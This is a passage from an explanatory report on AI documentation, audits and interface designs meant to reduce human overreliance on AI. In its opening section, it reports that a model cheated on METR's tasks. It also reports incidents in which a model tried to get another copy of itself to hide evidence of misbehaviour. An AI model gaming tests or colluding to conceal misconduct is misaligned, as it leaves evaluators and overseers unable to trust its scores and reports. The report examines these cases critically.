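| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and someone who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. But the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated. The highest suggests that it can do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, although METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long and the model did not solve some of them as intended.

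The middle figure is the least certain, although it looks like a sensible compromise. When METR excluded the cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Reporting the usual estimate with its interval of 5 to 40 hours would not have solved the problem, because both of the other estimates lie outside it. The interval does not account for the possibility that a different scoring rule is more appropriate. Calibrated documentation therefore needs to include the results under each reasonable rule, or at least a note that the choice of rule makes a large difference to the estimate.

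Readers can also misunderstand the unit. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon does not measure how long a model can run continuously. A manager who took "11.3 hours" to mean that the model could safely work alone overnight would be making that mistake, and forgetting that the model fails half the tasks of that length.

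Based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. That judgement is more informative than any of the three numbers, but harder for an outsider to check.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a *model card*, a short document about a trained model and how well it works. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal was meant partly to help people understand models and make decisions about them in a more standard way. The paper found that model cards were rare and often shallow, and its search for cards published by companies turned up only 28 models. The researchers were presenting their own tool for writing better cards, so they had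 a reason to emphasise the shortcomings of existing ones.

Model cards later became more common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most heavily downloaded models had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others.

Large AI companies now also publish *system cards*, which report safety tests of their most advanced models and some of the products built on them. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, covers subjects including invented facts, fairness, hacking and attempts to bypass its safeguards. But a general-purpose system has too many uses for one document to give an accuracy figure for each. A company that wants ChatGPT Agent to process its invoices may learn a lot about the risk of misuse from the card but still have to measure the error rate on invoices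 itself.

### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and their accuracy to be declared in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose, known circumstances that could affect its accuracy or create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also help deployers interpret the output. Both articles will apply from the same postponed dates as the oversight rules, December 2027 at the earliest.

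The eye-disease company's calibrated statement would largely meet these requirements, but the bare "95% accurate" would not, because it omits the circumstances that affect accuracy. Neither article mentions confidence intervals or base rates, however. A regulator could argue that a doctor needs the base rate to interpret a positive result, but it would be simpler for a technical standard to require providers to state it.

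In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) accepts that such standards may not be able to set an accuracy measure and a minimum score for every kind of system. The JRC says they should instead require providers to show that their chosen measures and thresholds are appropriate, and should specify how to measure accuracy reliably and report it. A provider of a screening program might then have to explain why it reported overall accuracy, which does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms.

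The JRC also wants the information to be "comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable for its intended audience". These aims can conflict, since adding tables makes the instructions more comprehensive but harder to read.

### How much do developers publish?

Two projects track what AI companies disclose, and both found large gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

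The fall from 58 to 40 points is not good evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also made some of the remaining questions stricter and added companies. As Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, the score measures disclosure, not the quality of the model.

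The answers to individual questions are more useful than the average for judging whether documentation could calibrate anyone's trust:

| Information about the company's main model | Companies that disclosed it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
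| Evidence of how well safety measures work | 3 |
| Outside organisations hired to test for risks | 5 |

Readers can therefore usually find a test score, but they cannot tell how much of it reflects questions the model saw in training. Models' prior exposure to test questions helped to discredit SWE-bench Verified. These figures describe models from the first half of 2025, and some companies may have disclosed more about later ones.

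*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, which are AI products that can take actions such as sending emails or filling in forms. The researchers searched for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and they found published scores on capability tests for nine.

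Only four of the agents had a system card of their own. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. Such disclosures can leave out important risks. Misreading a web page might be harmless in a chat, but the same error could cost the user money if an agent has access to their bank account.

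Agents for businesses had the largest gaps, with no public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Yet in Wan and colleagues' index, companies that sell mainly to businesses were the most open. Both results can hold because the index covers how companies develop models, while the agent figures cover the safety of particular products, most of them from other companies. Staufer and colleagues counted only public information, so a business customer may receive more after signing a contract, when it has already chosen the product.

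### Do readers rely on AI differently?

There is little evidence on whether good documentation changes how people use a system. In an experiment reported in *What's documented in AI?*, researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that previously had little or no documentation. The new cards were moderately correlated with more weekly downloads, but downloads don't show whether people overrely on a model. A thorough-looking card could even increase overtrust if it attracts users regardless of what it says about the model's limits.

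Research on other ways of presenting uncertainty is not much more encouraging. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected more detailed estimates to increase trust and reliance, and ranges to reduce them, but the effects were not that uniform. Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy influences trust, which suggests that people notice a headline figure, but not that they would correctly use an interval or a list of untested conditions.

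Researchers could test the longer statement directly by giving it to some doctors and the claim "95% accurate" to others, then having both groups review the same results from the eye-disease program. If the statement works as intended, doctors who read it should question negative results more often than the other group for patients with cataracts, but no more often for other patients.

Such an experiment would probably overstate the benefit, because its participants would have to read the document, whereas people at work may not. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant doubted that many people would read a whole card in advance and said that some turn to documentation only when they have a problem. Another thought a standard card was excellent for an engineer but was not sure it gave clients what they needed.

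Shorter summaries would help. A hospital manager choosing the eye-disease program mainly needs to know who was in the test, how many positive results will be right at her hospital, and what the company did not test. The doctor who reviews the results needs the warning about cataracts. Each summary would fit on half a page, with the full tables attached for specialists. But a provider might put its best figure in the summary and the bad news in an appendix.

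Documentation can have an effect even if few buyers read it. A regulator, a competitor or an injured patient's lawyer can compare a specific written claim with the product's performance. A company could defend "95% accurate" by choosing a favourable definition of accuracy afterwards, but a false statement about 400 patients at three named clinics would be much harder to explain away.

### Checking what providers write

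Companies have a financial interest in what they document about their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell their models, whereas admitting risks could expose them to lawsuits. That would help explain why far more companies published capability results than risk results.

Outside audits could correct some of this bias, but METR's evaluation shows that an auditor's independence can be limited. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight,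 though it also calls the evaluation an excellent step forward.

Giving the auditor a right to publish its conclusions, with only trade secrets removed, would address part of the problem. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to avoid offending them.

An auditor's access affects how readers should interpret a list of known failures. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected these problems and shared them. It said it might be more worried if a future model showed far fewer, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Testing for this, METR said, would require deep access to the company's internal systems. A short list of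 failures can mean that a system is good or that nobody looked hard enough, so documentation should also describe the search for failures.

Publishing the tests would let anyone repeat them without relying on one auditor. But published tests can end up in training data and inflate later scores. An auditor could avoid this by keeping the tests private and publishing only the method and results, though readers would then have to trust the auditor.

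Even an honest and well-audited provider cannot document everything. HubSpot, for example, sells software that businesses use to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that such a company cannot foresee every use, and that its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The customer would have to test the finished agent on its own work and record the results for the staff who use it.

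### When the product changes

Test results describe the version of a model the provider tested. All 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index publish a log of changes to their models, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. Those companies' customers may struggle to tell which model a published score describes. A doctor also cannot tell from a log entry such as "improved performance" whether last year's accuracy figure still holds.

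Providers could attach a version and a date to every figure, repeat the tests after each significant update, and mark any result they have not rechecked. The repeated tests have to include the breakdown by condition. If version 3.3 of the eye-disease program found all 360 cases without cataracts but only 20 of the 40 with them, it would still find 380 of the 400 cases overall, or 95%. But it would be much more dangerous than before for patients with cataracts. A provider that reused the same 400 photographs for years could end up tuning the program to them, so it would need to add new ones.

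Retesting costs money, and a company that updates its product every week could not repeat a clinical study each time. It could run a smaller automated test after minor updates and save the clinical study for larger changes. The company would then need to document which test the current version had passed.

The company that documents an AI agent does not always control updates to the model it runs on. Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run mainly on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and most of their makers do not develop those models. If the developer replaces the model, the agent's error rate may change even if the agent's maker changes nothing. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking the maker to name the exact model version, give notice before changing it, and rerun the buyer's test cases before the switch.

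## Which changes to interfaces, training and feedback reduce overreliance?

A document about an AI system's limits does little for someone who never opens it. Designers can instead change what people see and do when they get an answer, and employers can train staff or tell them how their past decisions turned out. Many of these measures make people accept fewer wrong answers, but some also make them reject more right ones. Whether people then make better decisions depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, then:

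Change in good decisions = *p* × fall in underreliance + (1 − *p*) × fall in overreliance

Suppose a measure cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points but raises underreliance by 5. If the AI is right half the time, people will make 7.5 more good decisions per hundred, but if it is right 90% of the time, they will make 2.5 fewer.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when it gives its reasons. In the study, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

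The last two columns of the table show the change in good decisions per hundred, compared with a bare answer. They are calculated with the formula above, assuming that people would behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy.

| Answer came with | Overreliance | Underreliance | Change if AI is right 50% of the time | Change if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% | | |
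| Explanation | 83% | 22% | +3 | +9 |
| Sources | 68% | 27% | +8 | +7 |
| Both | 77% | 20% | +7 | +12 |

The overreliance figures are high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer even without Theta. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Earlier research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found the same effect. Explanations can still be useful, because with a mostly accurate AI the extra right answers that people accept outnumber the extra wrong ones.

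Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make it easier to check an answer than to work it out. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only under this condition. Finding two numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can check 89 × 97 in a minute. But a patient who reads why a drug is safe for her may need a pharmacist's knowledge to notice what the explanation leaves out. People also need a reason to check. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped when people had to engage with them or gained something by doing so.

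Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its wrong answers. It wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83% when it was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and people may have found those three answers less plausible anyway. Software could look for contradictions and point them out, but the experiment did not test this.

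Sources reduced overreliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers.

A source that seems to confirm a wrong answer can do harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with help from a language model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's right answer 77% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But those who had been right also gave up their answer for the model's wrong one 65% of the time if they thought a source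 supported it, compared with 8% otherwise. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because they had already accepted the answer. A hospital that adds citations to a chatbot should still test whether they lead doctors to evidence against the chatbot's mistakes.

### Answering before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by making them answer first or wait. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such designs with 199 people, who were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. The AI was wrong about the ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

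When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, 64% of people who simply received its suggestion with an explanation chose that ingredient, compared with 48% of people with cognitive forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with cognitive forcing, but people without AI found it 49% of the time.

Across all questions, accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when the AI was wrong. On the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could be due to chance.

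Later results are mixed. "AI Watchdog" cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

Answering first is also hard to apply to longer work, such as writing a report, where there may be no single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had people question the AI's plan instead. Their 214 participants received a plan and a draft for each writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan. A plan to summarise product reviews might assume, for example, that the most common complaint is the most serious. Others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some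 did both exercises. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two exercises seemed to be ineffective or even harmful.

People may learn to click through any compulsory question. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their reflection machines could become a formality, and suggest follow-up questions that users cannot predict and that respond to what users write. They also warn that a user and a chatbot may adapt to each other over time until the questions no longer challenge the user. An hour-long experiment would not reveal this adaptation.

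### Hedges, highlights and confidence figures

Uncertainty displays are meant to make people doubt some answers more than others. The simplest is a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to research cited in "Is That Clear?", such hedges can reduce reliance on a model's answers. Their usefulness, like that of confident wording, depends on the model.

Confidence figures can show people more precisely which answers to check. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 70 with 95% confidence and 30 with 60%. If both figures are accurate, about 15 or 16 answers will be wrong, 12 of them in the low-confidence group. Someone with time to check 30 answers could find those 12 errors by checking that group, but only about five by choosing answers at random. If the model gave every answer 90% confidence, the figures would not help her choose. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable confidence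 figures are harder to calculate for language models than for earlier systems that made simple predictions.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlighting with two other measures in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was about equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw uncertain words highlighted, another saw a warning, and a third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from GPT-4o's.

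| Advice | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a warning | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer only implied | 37% | 42% |

People who received plain advice followed more than half of the wrong advice, even though they had answered first. Answering first may still have helped, but the experiment did not test this because no group saw the advice straight away.

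Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance. The rise in underreliance could be due to chance. If both changes are real, highlighting would do more harm than good whenever the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements. In the earlier example of an 80% accurate AI and a 60% accurate person, the AI was right in about 73% of disagreements.

The highlights may have failed to separate good advice from bad because they marked improbable words rather than doubtful claims. The darker colour marked words to which the model assigned a probability below about 37%. A word can be improbable just because several others would have fit equally well, and a false claim can consist of highly probable words.

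### Do warnings work?

Many chatbots display a line saying that AI can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested a warning that reminded people to verify the information and said that the AI might not know their full situation. On the logic questions, it was the only measure that clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. People who saw the warning were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw plain advice. On the jars, it did not clearly improve this balance. Each participant saw the warning only four times, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still notice it after months of use.

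*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings can also stop people from adopting an AI's bias. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue from patients with an invented disease. An AI advised them on the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of cells. They then judged 25 more without it. The table gives their error rates on the mix that the AI got wrong.

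| Experiment and message | AI on, no message | AI on, message | AI off, no message | AI off, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| 3: same message as in 2 | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

In the third experiment, people who never had AI advice made errors on 4% of these pictures at first and 6% later. The AI advice therefore led people into mistakes they would rarely have made alone, and some repeated them after the advice stopped.

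The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third, which repeated the test, it had no reliable benefit while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced copying afterwards, because only the unwarned group's later error rate differed significantly from that of people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups' error rates (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit is uncertain.

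They also recommend emphasising the error rate over the accuracy rate. This is plausible, but the difference between the two messages in the first experiment could be due to chance. They cite earlier research in which both versions reduced reliance by similar amounts.

The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on pictures where the AI was right. However, people could classify most of these pictures correctly by themselves, so they lost little by ignoring the AI. Warnings could do more harm on tasks where people need the AI's help.

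In the first experiment, people who received no message estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and their estimate was closer than that of either group that received a message. Like Skitka's students, they followed wrong advice without overestimating the system's average accuracy. A message about average accuracy would not have helped them identify the pictures the AI was likely to get wrong.

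### What could training add?

AI-literacy training is one response to overreliance, and Article 4 of the AI Act is meant to encourage it. But training had little success in the prescribing research, and the trial of doctors in Pakistan could not test the effect of training because all of the doctors had received it.

The effect of a training course probably depends on its content. Teaching people only that AI makes mistakes may make them more suspicious of all its output, including what is correct. A course that shows radiologists which cancers their software tends to miss could help them tell bad output from good. An employer could test this by randomly assigning staff to take the course now or later, then checking how both groups respond to right and wrong advice before the second group takes it.

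The test should also ask people how well they expect to do, because a course can raise confidence more than skill. Suppose staff catch 40% of errors before a course but believe they catch 50%, and afterwards catch 50% but believe they catch 80%. They now overestimate their performance by 30 points instead of 10. If their manager then drops a second reviewer who caught 40% of the remaining errors, the share of errors that get through will rise from 36% to 50%.

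Course evaluations that ask people whether they feel better at judging AI would miss this problem. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than when they made the right choice.

### Feedback and incentives at work

In the chatbot experiments, immediate feedback made people warier of an adviser that was always wrong, and financial incentives made them somewhat more careful. At work, the employer usually has to arrange both the feedback and the incentives.

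One way to give reviewers feedback is to have an expert audit a random sample of their decisions. If an AI makes errors in 2% of cases and the expert re-examines 50 cases a week, the audit will find about one AI error a week. That may be enough to monitor the system but not to teach each member of a large team. The expert could learn more per case by focusing on cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed. The audit would still need some random cases, because it would otherwise miss those where both made the same mistake.

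Planted errors give reviewers more practice at catching mistakes. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day for 250 days a year sees 12,500 outputs. If 0.1% are wrong, she will see about 12 errors. Planting one a week would add about 50 and raise the error rate to only about 0.5%. She should learn the answer soon after reviewing each planted case, and someone must remove the error before it can affect anyone.

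Other outcomes become known without anyone checking, but only later, as when a borrower defaults or a patient returns to hospital. An employer can record the AI's advice, the person's decision and the software version, then report the outcome to whoever made the decision. By then the software may have changed, so staff who read a report about last year's version could learn to distrust the software for a fault the provider has since fixed.

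Feedback needs to cover both the wrong advice staff followed and the right advice they rejected. Staff who hear only about the AI mistakes they missed have a reason to reject more of the AI's output, including what is right. A monthly table of the right and wrong advice they followed and rejected would show them both kinds of error. Feedback can also reduce underreliance, as it did for the managers who delegated more to a hiring algorithm after learning about their own mistakes.

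Incentives raise the same problem. A bonus for every AI error caught would encourage people to flag too much, and a target for files completed would encourage them to approve everything. Holding people accountable for overall accuracy, which reduced errors in Skitka's research, is better, but it requires the employer to know which decisions were accurate.

### When nobody learns the right answer

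Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. Suppose a bank approves 800 loan applications and refuses 200, including 60 from people who would have repaid. Its loan officers will find out which of the 800 borrowers default but not that the 60 would have repaid, which could make them too strict. The bank could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and track repayment, but it would lose money on some of them. A hospital could not ethically withhold a treatment that it believes a patient needs just to see whether an AI's advice was wrong.

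Advice about careers or relationships may have no right answer to compare it with, even later. Experts can still check the facts in such advice and judge its reasoning without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. Their agreement would be some evidence of quality, but they could share mistaken assumptions.

### Changing the model's answers

Developers could also make a model's wording match its likely accuracy. For example, the model could hedge when it assigns a low probability to its own answer, since in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. Readers would still have to notice the hedges and interpret them correctly.

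A model can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and tests that penalise wrong answers would encourage this. Abstaining keeps users from following a wrong answer, but its effect on them depends on what they do next. Suppose a model is right on half of 30 hard two-option questions, and users follow 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. They will get about 17 right. If the model abstains on all 30 and users guess, they will get about 15. If they look the answers up and succeed 90% of the time, they will get about 27. A model that abstains may therefore need to direct users to a better source.

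Bo and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence about withholding answers, because the implied-answer group had to do the last step of the jar calculation themselves. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57%, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. The model withheld good and bad answers alike. A model that withheld only doubtful answers should cause less underreliance, if it could identify them.

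Another option is to show a partial solution. "AI Watchdog" cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less likely still when they saw the complete solution.

### The cost of slowing people down

In the experiment with Theta, people spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. If opening it caused the whole difference in their accuracy, and the AI was right 90% of the time, they would spend about 14 minutes checking for every extra right answer. That would be worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a trivia question.

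Users also tend to dislike the measures that protect them. All three of Bo and colleagues' measures made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. The participants in "To Trust or to Think" who most trusted and liked the system did worst when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but looking for assumptions reduced overreliance more.

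A company that chooses its interface by user ratings could therefore remove the most effective protection. It also has a commercial reason to do so if extra steps drive customers to a competitor, while the harm from mistakes falls on the customers. A business that buys AI for its staff has more reason to accept the delay, because at least some of their errors harm the business.

Removing friction is sometimes justified, however. Anthropic's automated classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did when they had to approve every command. Designers can also save the extra steps for decisions where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. This would take less time and might keep people from ignoring the steps.

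The table below compares the measures. Where it gives two percentages, the first is without the measure and the second is with it.

| Measure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Often rises (78% to 83%); can fall if checking is easy | Falls (33% to 22%) | Fairly strong that they raise acceptance of right and wrong answers |
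| Sources | Falls if they are accurate (78% to 68%); may rise sharply if they seem to support a wrong answer | Falls | Moderate; depends on the sources |
| Visible contradictions | Falls (83% to 70%) | Unknown | Weak; three questions |
| Answering first or other forcing | Falls in some tasks (64% to 48%), not in others | Probably rises in some tasks | Moderate but mixed |
| First-person hedges | Falls | Rises if the model hedges right answers | Limited |
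| Numerical confidence | Should fall if the figures are accurate | Should fall if the figures are accurate | Weak for language models |
| Highlighted words | Falls (56% to 38%) | May rise (34% to 48%) | One experiment |
| General warnings | Falls in some experiments, not in others | No clear change | Moderate for first use; weak for long-term use |
| AI-literacy training | Little success in prescribing research; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Weak |
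| Prompt feedback on accuracy | Falls when errors are frequent | Can fall if people learn about their own errors | Good in experiments; weak for ordinary work |
| Pay or accountability for accuracy | Falls, but far from zero | Unclear | Moderate |
| Models that abstain or match wording to accuracy | Should fall | Depends on how well the model identifies doubtful answers | Mostly indirect |
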